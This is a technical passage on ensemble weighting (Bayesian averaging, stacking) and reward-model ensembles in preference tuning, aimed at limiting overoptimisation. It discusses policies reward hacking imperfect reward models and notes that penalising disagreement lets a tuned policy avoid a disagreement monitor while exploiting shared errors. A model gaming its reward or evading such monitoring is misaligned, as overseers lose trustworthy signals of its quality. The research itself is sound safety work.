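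### Three ways to set the weights

All three methods combine the predictions of K models into a weighted sum:

p(y|x) = w₁ · p₁(y|x) + … + w_K · p_K(y|x)

The weights can't be negative, and they add up to one.

Uniform averaging sets every weight to 1/K and needs no data.

Bayesian model averaging treats the models as rival hypotheses about how the data arose. Each model's weight is its posterior probability of being the true one:

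w_k = P(M_k) · p(D|M_k) / Σ_j P(M_j) · p(D|M_j)

Here P(M_k) is the prior probability of model k, and p(D|M_k) is the probability that the model gives to the whole dataset D. If the model has finished training and the items in D are independent, p(D|M_k) is the product of the probabilities it gives to the right answers.

Stacking ignores the question of which model is true and chooses the weights whose combined prediction scores best:

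maximise Σ_i log[w₁ · p₁(y_i|x_i) + … + w_K · p_K(y_i|x_i)]

Stacking dates from 1992, when it applied to predictions of single numbers. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) extended it to whole probability distributions. Because the formula scores the mixture one item at a time, a model can get weight by doing well on items where the others do badly. A model would score too well on items it had trained on, so each item's prediction has to come from a version trained without that item. Base models used without further training don't need this step, provided the items weren't in their pretraining text.

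For preferences, an item could be a comparison that judges have already made, with their preferred answer treated as correct. A reward model assigns a probability to that choice through the Bradley-Terry formula. A base model that hasn't been fine-tuned predicts text rather than judges' choices, so developers would need a substitute, such as the probability it assigns to one answer relative to the other. The learned weights would then be reliable only to the extent that this substitute predicts what judges prefer.

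### Why Bayesian averaging ends up with one model

The Bayesian weights rest on the assumption that one of the candidate models generated the data. If one did, and the priors are right, no other weights predict better on average. In the more realistic situation, which statisticians call M-open, none of the candidates is true and nobody can write down the true model. Base models are clearly in this situation, since none of them is the process people use to judge answers.

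In the M-open case, more data push the Bayesian weights toward the single model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, however close the runner-up is. The weights are the correct probabilities that each model generated all the data, assuming that one of them did. With enough data, one of these probabilities will be close to 1 even when that assumption is false.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means of 1 through 8. Bayesian averaging converges on the candidate with mean 3. Each observation adds an average of 0.1 to the log-odds of that candidate over the one with mean 4, so after 100 observations the odds are typically about 22,000 to 1. But the log-odds vary so much by chance that the candidate with mean 4 is ahead about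 one time in six. Bayesian averaging can therefore be very confident in the candidate that is farther from the true distribution.

Stacking instead produced a combination of candidates, which predicted new data better than Bayesian averaging did, except when the sample was extremely small. It couldn't match the true distribution exactly, because no mixture of these candidates is a single normal distribution centred on 3.4.

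Bayesian averaging also handles near-copies of a model poorly. When Yao and colleagues added copies of the candidate with mean 4, its total Bayesian weight rose with each copy and the predictions got worse. The stacked prediction didn't change, because adding a copy doesn't change which predictions the mixture can produce.

Near-copies are common among base models because developers release several versions of one family and train on overlapping text. They are a problem for equal weights too. The two models in the earlier yes/no example, at 0.95 and 0.05, have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.71 bits. With nine copies of the first model and one of the second, the divergence falls to 0.30 bits, although the extra copies add no information about the question. Developers who use equal weights should therefore count each family once.

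### Two cases with the same disagreement

Suppose that pair of models, A with 0.95 and B with 0.05, is given a new yes/no prompt. Developers can learn weights for the models from 100 items with known answers. The weighted divergence is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the weighted average of the entropies of the models' individual predictions.

In the first case, A gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on every known item, and B gives it 0.7. Any weight on B lowers the stacking score, so stacking gives A all the weight. Bayesian averaging with equal priors gives B a weight of about 0.0000016, because it multiplies together the ratios of 0.7/0.8 from the 100 known items.

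In the second case, the models have different strengths. A gives the right answer 0.9 on 55 items and 0.5 on the other 45, while B gives it 0.5 on the 55 and 0.9 on the 45. The Bayesian odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.5)⁵⁵⁻⁴⁵ = 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1, for a weight of 0.997. Stacking maximises

55 · log(0.5 + 0.4w) + 45 · log(0.9 − 0.4w)

where w is the weight on A. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 0.675.

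| Weights for the new prompt | Weight on A | Combined chance of "yes" | Disagreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, in either case | 0.5 | 50% | 0.71 bits |
| Bayesian, first case | nearly 1 | 95% | about 0 |
| Stacking, first case | 1 | 95% | 0 |
| Bayesian, second case | 0.997 | 95% | 0.01 bits |
| Stacking, second case | 0.675 | 66% | 0.64 bits |

For each known item, divide B's probability for the right answer by A's. When A is the better model overall, stacking gives B some weight exactly when the average of these ratios is above 1. Bayesian averaging uses their product instead. In the first case, every ratio is 0.875, so stacking gives B no weight and Bayesian averaging gives it very little. In the second, 55 ratios are about 0.56 and 45 are 1.8. Their average is 1.12, so stacking keeps B, but their product is 1/357, so Bayesian averaging gives B little weight.

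The Bayesian weight in the second case is also sensitive to a few items, because it depends only on how many more items suit A than B, which is ten here. If five of the items that suit A had suited B instead, the weight would be 0.5 and nearly all the lost disagreement would return. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, the odds on A would exceed 10²⁵ to 1, while the stacking weight would still be 0.675.

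The review *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) interprets a Bayesian weight as the probability that a model is the true one, and a stacking weight as roughly the probability that a model gives the best prediction for a randomly drawn item. The approximation is good only when the models' predictions are far apart, which is why the stacking weight in the second case is 0.675 and not 0.55. If the models gave 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.5, it would be 0.551.

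Both probabilities apply to items like the 100 known ones. Suppose these were comparisons between summaries, and the new prompt asks whether love is greater than freedom. In the first case, B was only slightly worse at summaries, yet the learned weights exclude it completely from an unrelated question. The models disagree on the new prompt as much as before, but the weighted measure of their disagreement is now zero. This is a serious flaw in a warning sign, because the method is most likely to give no warning where the data are least informative.

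However, if the new prompt does resemble the known items, A's better record is relevant, and equal weights will show a lot of disagreement that comes from B's mistakes. Learned weights therefore make sense for predicting answers to familiar prompts. For detecting unfamiliar prompts, it seems better to exclude clearly weak models first and weight the rest equally.

Equal weights may also lose little accuracy. In the second case, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right answers is 0.704 for the stacked mixture, 0.700 for equal weights, and 0.691 for A alone. A hundred items are hardly enough to distinguish a weight of 0.5 from one of 0.675.

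All of these schemes average the models' predictions, so the combined prediction doesn't show how much the models disagree. The stacked 66% in the second case could also have come from two models that both predicted 66%.

### Letting the weights depend on the prompt

In the second case, if A's 55 good items were about science and B's 45 were about history, developers could raise the probability of the right answers from about 0.7 to 0.9 by relying on A for science and B for history.

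Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, make the weights a function of the input:

w_k(x) = exp(α_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(α_j(x))

Each α_k(x) is a score for how well model k suits inputs like x. Learning these scores separately for each group of inputs works badly when groups are small, because chance results on a few items can push a weight to nearly 0 or 1. The method assumes that a model's scores for different groups come from a normal distribution with a shared mean and spread, and it learns both from the data. The fewer items a group has, the further its weights move from its own best weights toward the shared average.

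One example uses a survey that asked 3,020 people in Bangladesh whether they would switch from an arsenic-contaminated well to a neighbour's. Only 7% had at least a high school education. Separate stacking was overconfident in general, and the weights it gave this group mostly reflected chance. Hierarchical stacking pulled the group's weights toward those of the other groups. It also predicted held-out answers better than separate stacking, ordinary stacking or picking the best single model.

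Yao and colleagues describe the method as immune to covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs. If science questions grow from 55% to 90% of what users ask, the separate weights for science and history remain correct, whereas a single overall weight would be out of date. But this holds only if every kind of input in the new mix also occurred in the training data and the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Preference tuning has problems with prompts of a kind that did not occur in the training data, which break the first condition.

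For an entirely new kind of prompt, the method can use only the shared average. In the science and history example, that average would be fairly even, so most of the disagreement would remain. If A were slightly better in every known group, the average would favour A, and much of the disagreement would disappear again.

One of their experiments does look at inputs beyond most of the data. They fitted two curves to noisy points, one of which was wigglier and followed the points more closely. Ordinary stacking gave that curve more weight because it fitted better overall, although it was less reliable away from the points. In the outer regions, hierarchical stacking predicted new points better than an exact Bayesian analysis using the correct model. It did so partly by returning to nearly equal weights in one of those regions, which is some support for starting with equal weights. However, this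 was a single artificial dataset with one input variable, and prompts vary in far more ways.

Developers would also have to decide which features of a prompt the weights may depend on. Yao and colleagues advise against using many, because the weights then start to fit noise. A warning about unfamiliar prompts needs features that distinguish them from familiar ones, and those are hard to specify in advance.

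Two parts of the method could still be useful for the warning. Yao and colleagues suggest scoring each model on whole groups it hasn't trained on when the goal is to predict for a new group. Developers could do this with reward models by, for example, retraining them without any comparisons about news and then testing them on news. The resulting weights would at least reflect how well each model extrapolates to a topic it has no comparisons for.

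The method also estimates how uncertain each weight is, and we expect this uncertainty to be large for groups with little data. But it doesn't appear in the final prediction because the mixture is linear in the weights, so using their average gives the same result as using their full distribution. Developers would have to report the uncertainty in the weights separately, as they must with the models' predictions.

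### An experiment with programs written by a language model

A recent experiment on Large Language Bayes, a system Justin Domke introduced in 2025, shows how differently the two methods can set their weights. A user describes a problem in words, and a language model writes many small statistical programs that might describe the data. The system fits each program to the data and combines the results by Bayesian averaging. Because the experiment combines programs written by one language model, rather than several language models, it bears on the weighting schemes but not directly on base models.

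*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaced the Bayesian weights with stacking weights. The three tasks were to predict US counties' expected yearly losses from hurricanes, inland flooding and wildfires. For each task, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote 250 programs. The researchers removed duplicates and programs that didn't run, fitted the rest to 20 counties, and tested the combined predictions on 10 others.

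| Task | Largest Bayesian weight | Largest stacking weights | Test score, Bayesian | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

The test score is the log-probability of the held-out losses, so higher is better. Bayesian averaging effectively chose one program each time, based on only 20 counties. Stacking gave the program that averaging chose almost no weight in the hurricane task and only a third of the weight in the wildfire task. Yet the test scores were nearly the same throughout.

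Bhide and colleagues conclude that stacking represents uncertainty about the models better without losing accuracy. Their claim about uncertainty is less secure than their claim about accuracy. They measure how widely the weights are spread by 1/Σw², which is 1 when a single program has all the weight and about 1.9 for stacking on inland flooding. But this doesn't measure disagreement, because two programs that make identical predictions could share the weight equally and score 2.

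Something like this may have happened with inland flooding. The stacked score matches the single program's score to three decimal places, which would be a strange coincidence if the second program, with 41% of the weight, made very different predictions for the test counties. The researchers removed duplicates by comparing code, which misses programs that are written differently but do the same thing. Calculating the divergence between the two programs' predictions would show whether that happened here.

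The researchers also modified the stacking in this experiment by adding a penalty for moving away from the Bayesian weights, and they used validation data to choose its strength. Without the penalty, the weights might have spread further. Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the weights recover the true epistemic uncertainty, and that the result depends on how good and how varied the programs are. Results with base models would depend on the quality and variety of the models in the same way, since no weighting scheme can reveal a possibility that every model leaves out.

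### Tuning toward several base models at once

Developers can also combine base models inside preference tuning. Standard tuning penalises the policy for moving away from one starting model. With several reference models Q₁ to Q_K, the goal becomes to maximise

average r(x, y) − λ · Σ_i α_i · KL(π ‖ Q_i)

The numbers α_i are positive, add up to one and set how much each reference model counts. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the first exact solution. It rests on rewriting the penalty. Written out in full, the weighted sum of KL divergences is

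Σ_y π(y) · log[π(y) / (Q₁(y)^α₁ · … · Q_K(y)^α_K)]

The product in the denominator is a weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities. It generally doesn't add up to one over all the answers. Let F be its sum, and let G be the distribution that results from dividing it by F. Then

Σ_i α_i · KL(π ‖ Q_i) = KL(π ‖ G) − log F

Tuning toward several models is therefore the same as tuning toward the single model G, and the best policy is proportional to G(y) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). The log-odds between two answers start from the weighted average of the reference models' log-odds. If one model favours "Love" by 4 to 1, the other favours "Freedom" by 4 to 1, and the two have equal weight, the tuned policy starts from even odds. Its behaviour no longer depends on which of the two models the developers chose as the reference.

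The leftover term, −log F, measures how much the reference models disagree. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they diverge. For the models that assign "yes" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, F is 2 · √(0.95 · 0.05), or about 0.44, so −log₂ F is 1.20 bits. −log F is the geometric spread that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer to the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

But −log F doesn't contain π, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. For two models that both say "yes" half the time, G is a coin flip, just as it is for the earlier pair. With the same reward, the two pairs therefore give identical tuned policies, although the first pair disagrees by 1.20 bits and the second doesn't disagree at all.

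Developers could keep F instead. The average of Q₁(y)^α₁ · … · Q_K(y)^α_K / π(y) over answers sampled from the policy is an estimate of F. Tuning already requires all of these probabilities, so this would give a disagreement score for each training prompt with almost no extra computation. The estimate would be noisy for long answers and for policies that have moved far from the reference models.

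Reversing the two distributions inside each KL divergence makes the penalty Σ_i α_i · KL(Q_i ‖ π). The reference models then combine by their ordinary average instead, and the leftover term is their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.71 bits for the same pair. That term doesn't affect the best policy either.

The choice between the two averages matters when models favour different answers. Suppose one model gives "Love" 90%, "Family" 9% and "Freedom" 1%, while another swaps the figures for "Love" and "Freedom". The ordinary average gives "Love" and "Freedom" about 46% each and leaves "Family" at 9%. The geometric mean gives them 34% each and raises "Family" to 32%, because neither model gives it a very low probability. The geometric mean also gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under even one model. It can make a compromise answer common even though none of the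 models favoured it, and someone reading the tuned model's answers could not tell that the compromise came from disagreement.

The paper is purely theoretical. It proves how quickly such tuning improves with more comparisons, assuming rewards stay within fixed bounds and the reference models sufficiently cover the answers that matter. The method has yet to be tested with real base models from different developers, and their different vocabularies would make even calculating G awkward.

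### Averaging the models' parameters

Averaging the networks' parameters instead of their predictions takes less computation. *Model soups* (2022) reported that averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned models often gives a better model than choosing the best one, and that the result takes no extra computation to run. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes equally averaging the parameter changes from two tuning runs of an image generator, only one of which used rewards designed to prevent reward hacking.

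In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to reward models. They fine-tuned several copies of one small Google language model on the same comparisons of summaries, varying settings such as the learning rate and the order of the data, and averaged the copies' parameters into a single reward model. A policy tuned with the averaged model beat one tuned with an ordinary reward model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the larger language model that had also labelled the training comparisons, so the result may have been biased towards policies that matched that model's preferences.

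Parameter averaging makes uncertainty harder to measure because it merges the copies into one model, leaving no separate scores to compare. A high score from that model could mean that all the copies gave high scores or that a few gave very high scores that outweighed the rest.

A less obvious disadvantage of averaging parameters is that it tends to remove whatever the copies disagreed about. Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer model in which each copy learns a given feature of good answers with probability p. Averaging the copies' scores makes the feature's influence proportional to p, while averaging their parameters makes it proportional to p², because the feature has to be present in both layers. If 90% of copies learn one feature and 20% learn another, averaging scores makes the first 4.5 times as influential as the second, and averaging parameters makes it about 20 times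 as influential.

This can help when the rare features are mistakes. The researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels and compared the two kinds of average for a pair of reward models. The parameter average fitted the flipped labels less closely and was slightly more accurate on summaries from new sources. But features that only some copies learn also make the copies disagree on unfamiliar prompts, and they may be legitimate readings of the comparisons. If a fifth of the copies have learned to reward caution about medicines, the parameter average will barely reflect that preference.

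Weight averaging also can't be used across base models. According to Ramé and colleagues, it works only because the models being averaged share their pretraining, which keeps their parameters close enough to average. Networks trained separately from scratch can store the same knowledge in quite different parameters, and averaging them generally produces a poor model. This rules out pretrain ensembles and any mix of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

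Reward models from different families have to be combined through their scores. *BaseReward* (2025) did this with reward models built on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which handle both images and text. It tried a plain average and weights based on validation accuracy, and found that combining models improved results substantially. This approach requires running every model on every answer, but the separate scores remain available for comparison.

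## Does acting on the disagreement improve preference tuning?

Acting on disagreement can improve preference tuning, but penalising it is less certain to help than averaging several reward models. Lowering the reward for disputed answers worked very well when a larger model judged the answers in place of people, but about as well as averaging when people made the comparisons. Nearly all the experiments used reward models built on a single pretrained model, so they don't establish how well a warning from several base models would work.

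Developers can respond to a warning by lowering the reward for disputed answers, dropping those answers from tuning, collecting new comparisons about them, or having the finished model decline the prompt or pass it to a stronger judge. Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, even though collecting comparisons is the obvious remedy for missing data. Most later research is about changing the reward.

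### Turning several scores into one reward

Suppose K reward models give an answer the scores r₁ to r_K. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them:

- **Mean:** m = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K
- **Minimum:** the lowest of r₁, …, r_K
- **Penalised mean:** m − c · v, where v = Σ (r_k − m)² / K is the variance of the scores and c sets the size of the penalty

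A common variant subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, √v, instead. Here is how the rules rank two answers, each scored by five reward models:

| Rule | Answer A (6, 6, 6, 6, 1) | Answer B (5, 4, 4, 4, 3) | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 4.0 | A |
| Minimum | 1.0 | 3.0 | B |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 4.6 | 3.96 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 3.0 | 3.8 | B |
| Mean − standard deviation | 3.0 | 3.37 | B |

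The cautious rules are right to choose B if the fifth model's score reflects a real fault in A, but if the score is just a quirk of that model, they reject the better answer. The appropriate size of c also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score were ten times larger, the 0.1 penalty would favour B, while the standard deviation rule would rank the answers as before.

### An early success with an artificial judge

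Coste and colleagues needed to know the true quality of more answers than they could afford to have people judge, so they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as the judge. It labelled pairs of answers to about 46,000 prompts, and much smaller reward models learned from those labels. Because human judges often disagree, they also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. Each ensemble had five reward models that started from the same pretrained Pythia model and differed only in their random seeds.

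The first experiments used best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The plain mean also improved the score, so much of the benefit came from using several models. But with noisy labels, the plain mean eventually led to overoptimisation (the reward keeps rising while the gold score falls), while the minimum and the penalised mean did not.

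In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which constrained the policy enough to lower its final score.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the reward models during tuning. With noisy labels, it rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximised the mean reward, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The penalty therefore kept the policy away from answers the reward models disagreed on, as intended.

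### Why human comparisons are harder

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, and found that penalising disagreement worked about as well as taking the mean. A likely reason for the difference is that the gold model both labelled the training data and graded the results. If it scored lists too highly, a policy that wrote more lists would count as a success, whereas the same policy could count as a failure if people wrote the labels and an outside judge graded the results.

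The artificial noise was also unusually harmless, because flipping labels at random makes good and bad answers harder to tell apart but doesn't consistently favour any kind of bad answer. Human judgements can contain consistent patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every reward model extends too far.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes mathematically how such shared errors limit an ensemble. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the true reward of a policy tuned on their mean approaches the best achievable value as models are added. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models, so halving it takes about four times as many models. If the models share a bias, adding more of them makes the policy converge instead to the one that is best according to the biased reward.

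One experiment with separately pretrained evaluators is also discouraging. Rentschler and Roberts combined four of them by averaging their log-probabilities of "Yes", but this didn't prevent reward hacking. Averaging log-probabilities is already a fairly cautious rule, because one evaluator that assigns "Yes" a very low probability can remove most of an answer's reward. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth assigns it 0.001, the reward is the same as if all four had assigned it 0.18. A harsher penalty for disagreement might have worked better.

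### Is caution the right response to uncertainty?

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual rules are versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the reward models' range of scores with a worse one, but pays a price for straying far from it. With λ as that price, the resulting reward is

−λ · log[average of exp(−r_k / λ)]

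The formula gives the mean when λ is very large, because the adversary can do little, and the minimum when λ is close to zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives exactly m − v/(2λ), which is the penalised mean with c = 1/(2λ). Hahami and colleagues set λ equal to the weight of the KL penalty in tuning, so developers have one fewer setting to choose. They acknowledge that the two weights serve different purposes and needn't be equal.

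The variance version can penalize an answer far too heavily. For answer A, with λ at 0.1, it gives a reward of −15, although no model scored the answer below 1. The full formula gives about 1.2. But anything more elaborate than a variance is hard to estimate with a small ensemble, and even the variance estimate is rough. With five models and normally distributed scores, its typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

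Korbak and colleagues proposed a Bayesian reading of tuning in which exp(r/λ) acts as the likelihood. If the reward is uncertain, the natural Bayesian step is to average this likelihood over the possible rewards, which gives λ · log[average of exp(r_k / λ)]. This value is never below the mean reward, so uncertainty, surprisingly, raises the reward. With λ at 1, answer A gets about 5.8 and B about 4.2, while the cautious formula gives them 2.6 and 3.8.

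So uncertainty alone doesn't justify a penalty. A penalty is justified only if the reward models may be wrong in ways their spread of scores doesn't capture, and tuning will push the model toward those errors. This seems a good reason, given how often reward hacking occurs, but the right amount of caution is then a matter of judgement. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test which amount works best.

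### Making it more expensive to move

Another approach leaves the average reward alone and raises the price of moving away from the starting model when the reward is uncertain. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* multiplies the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its reward. The ideal policy is then proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(m(x, y) / (b · v(x, y)))

where b is a constant. An answer needs a high average reward relative to its variance to gain much probability.

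In the main test, researchers tuned GPT-2 with ten reward models that shared a frozen Gemma model, and used a larger Llama-based reward model to measure true quality. They trained 80 policies with the new method and 80 with ordinary tuning. The average true reward was about the same (0.34 and 0.31, respectively), but the new method's results varied much less between runs. 5% of its policies scored below the starting model, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones.

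Some of that improvement may have come from a stronger overall penalty. In the published algorithm, the ordinary method has a KL weight of 1, so the new method penalises movement more wherever the variance exceeds 1. A policy that moves less usually varies less too. Tuning with a uniform penalty of the same average strength would show how much the uncertainty estimates contributed.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, compare methods more fairly by limiting each to the same distance from the starting model. They prove that, for small updates and errors that follow a bell curve, the safest way to measure that distance is to weight it by the uncertainty in the rewards. That method is impractical for language models, so they instead centre each reward within its prompt and divide it by its variance. For A and B, whose variances are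 4 and 0.4, this shrinks A's lead from 1 to about 0.45.

They used 20 reward models, all built on Llama 3.2 1B, and measured how often tuning left a policy worse than it started according to a separate reward model trained on human preferences:

| Policy and permitted distance | Ordinary tuning | Mean − 0.1 × variance | Reward divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, smallest | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
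| Pythia 1.4B, largest | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, smallest | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, largest | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

The penalty that worked for Coste and colleagues made almost no difference here, but dividing by the variance helped a lot with Qwen. These figures measure the risk of making a policy worse, not its average improvement.

Arbitrary constants in the scores may explain part of the contrast. Banerjee and colleagues measured the disagreement among ten reward models on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the median variance was 4.44 for the preferred answer's score but only 0.01 for the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. The models agreed almost completely on that difference, and their scores varied mainly by a constant added to both answers. Subtracting a variance penalty that is nearly the same for both answers hardly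 changes their order. Dividing by that variance does have an effect, but on reasoning prompts it weakens training where the models agree on the difference. Centring each model's scores first would avoid this.

The same arithmetic applies to the original proposal. A divergence between base models is one number for the whole prompt. Subtracting it from the reward of every answer would change nothing, because tuning depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. The divergence would have an effect only if it were used to shrink those differences or to raise the KL penalty at that prompt. For example, if tuning would multiply the odds of an answer by 20, tripling the penalty would reduce that factor to about 2.7.

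A prompt gets a higher penalty because different base models start from different points, and that penalty keeps each tuned model closer to its own starting point. On the "greatest thing" question, Gemma tuned with the higher penalty would keep favouring "Love" and Llama would keep favouring "Freedom". The higher penalty limits the damage from a bad reward, but it doesn't make either answer better founded.

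### Uncertainty estimates from a single pretrained model

All these methods depend on the quality of the uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of producing them without training several full models:

- 20 small networks, or heads, on top of one language model
- eight sets of LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights
- 20 random patterns of switched-off units in one tuned model, a technique called dropout
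- one linear head with a mathematical formula for its uncertainty

Each method gives a range of plausible rewards for an answer. The researchers call a prediction confident if the ranges for the two answers don't overlap. Their main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. A model that gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident about 60 of those and 5 of the wrong ones, scores about 0.58. If it were confident about all 100, it would score 0.40.

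No method was consistently best. Model size and starting point mattered most, and methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They deliberately didn't tune any policies, so their results can't show whether a better score leads to less reward hacking. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes an earlier comparison that covered reward hacking, in which ensembles of adapters were more effective than ensembles of linear heads.

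*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single reward model instead of an ensemble. The model predicts several points in the range of ratings an answer might get, and the width of that range measures its uncertainty. The method then gives answers with more uncertain rewards less influence on tuning. This matters in methods that judge each answer against others to the same prompt. In the paper's example, a padded answer wrongly gets a reward of 20, which raises the average reward for four answers to 9. A helpful answer with a reward of 8 is then below average, so tuning discourages it.

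Their results give some idea of how much abstaining could help. On ratings of helpfulness, the average error was 0.42 for the half of the answers about which the model was most confident, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary reward model on a random half. On a larger dataset of overall ratings, the figures were 0.46 and 0.83. Part of the improvement may come from better predictions rather than from abstaining, and abstaining on half the prompts has an obvious drawback.

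Pan and colleagues claim that their method also reduces reward hacking, but their experiments measure only how well it predicts existing ratings. A wide predicted range may not indicate extrapolation, because it can also mean that raters differ, which more data wouldn't change. And the guarantee that the ranges contain the true rating applies only to answers like those used to calibrate them, while tuning produces new kinds of answers.

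### Measuring distance from the comparisons

The linear head in RewardUQ suggests a more direct way to detect extrapolation, which is to measure how far an answer lies from the preference data. Let z be the list of numbers with which a frozen language model represents a prompt and answer together. The uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + κI

The sum runs over all the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ represent the preferred and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix, and κ is a small constant. H records the directions in which the compared answers differed. Suppose there are two features, κ is 1, and there are 99 comparisons, each between answers that differ by one unit in the first feature only. An answer represented as (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, while (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because no compared answers differed in the second feature.

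This measure has clear advantages over disagreement. It needs only one model, and it depends directly on which comparisons the developers have collected. In the simplified form that RewardUQ uses, it doesn't depend on which answer won, so developers can calculate how much a new comparison would reduce the uncertainty before paying anyone to judge it. It could also flag the earlier question about two interacting medicines, which disagreement among base models misses.

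However, distance also produces false alarms. A question about the capital of a country that never appears in the comparisons may look unfamiliar, although a preference for correct answers extends to it. More seriously, the measure depends on the model's representation. If the model represents cautious and confident medical answers almost identically, the formula won't show that the comparisons never distinguished them, though another base model might separate them clearly. Calculating the distance in two or three base models would combine the two ideas, and a prompt that is far from the data in any of them would deserve a closer look.

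### What several pretrained models cost and add

Ensembles of heads on a shared model need by far the fewest computing resources. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ten heads on a frozen Gemma model took up 9.34 GB, compared with about 90 GB for ten full models. Adapters need more resources, so RewardUQ tested them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Full reward models from several families need the most, since each has to be trained separately and score every answer during tuning, though developers can start from released base models instead of pretraining their own.

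A formula from Afrin and Shihab shows what the extra expense might achieve. If the errors of J reward models have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

independent models would. Five models with a correlation of 0.4 are worth about 1.9 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 1.7. Lowering the correlation can therefore matter more than adding members, which is the best argument for using different base models. How much different pretraining lowers it in practice is uncertain, and Eisenstein and colleagues found only a modest gain from averaging across pretraining runs.

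Searching less is cheaper than any ensemble. Afrin and Shihab prove that, when extreme errors are rare, the quality lost by selecting the answer with the highest reward is at most

2 · √(2s · log n)

Here, s bounds the variability of the average reward's error and n is the number of candidate answers. Reducing n from 12,500 to 16 lowers this limit by about 46%. Getting the same reduction from better reward models would require cutting s by a factor of about 3.4, which is hard to do by averaging models whose errors are strongly correlated. But the best of 16 answers will usually be worse than the best of 12,500.

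Comparing base models without further training takes much less compute than training a reward model on each. Running five models of 8 billion parameters over 100,000 texts of 500 tokens should take less than a day on one data-centre processor, assuming roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making 100,000 human comparisons would take years of work. Even a weak signal could justify the computing time, provided developers use it only to decide where to look.

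### A modest practical use

A sensible first step is to use disagreement to choose prompts for people to check, without feeding it into the reward. A developer collecting 10,000 new preference comparisons might take 4,000 on prompts where base models diverge, 3,000 on prompts far from the existing data, and 3,000 on prompts chosen at random. The random prompts can catch cases that the other two methods miss, and they provide a baseline for testing whether disagreement between base models is a useful signal. If judges' choices contradict the current reward model no more often on the disputed prompts than on the random ones, the developer can stop comparing base models.

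During tuning, a reasonable reward is the average of the centred scores from a few reward models of different families. Disagreement among the models can then serve as a monitor. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, it more than doubled as the policy exploited the average, so a sharp rise would be a good time to pause and ask judges about recent answers. Penalising disagreement would make it a less useful monitor, because the policy would learn to avoid answers the models disagree on while remaining free to exploit errors they all share.

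Finding those shared errors takes outside checks, which have errors of their own. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two independent sources, such as a program that verifies answers and a judge from outside the ensemble. They would measure the reward models' errors against each source separately, then calculate the covariance between the two sets of measurements. This removes the noise from the sources if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the reward models' errors.
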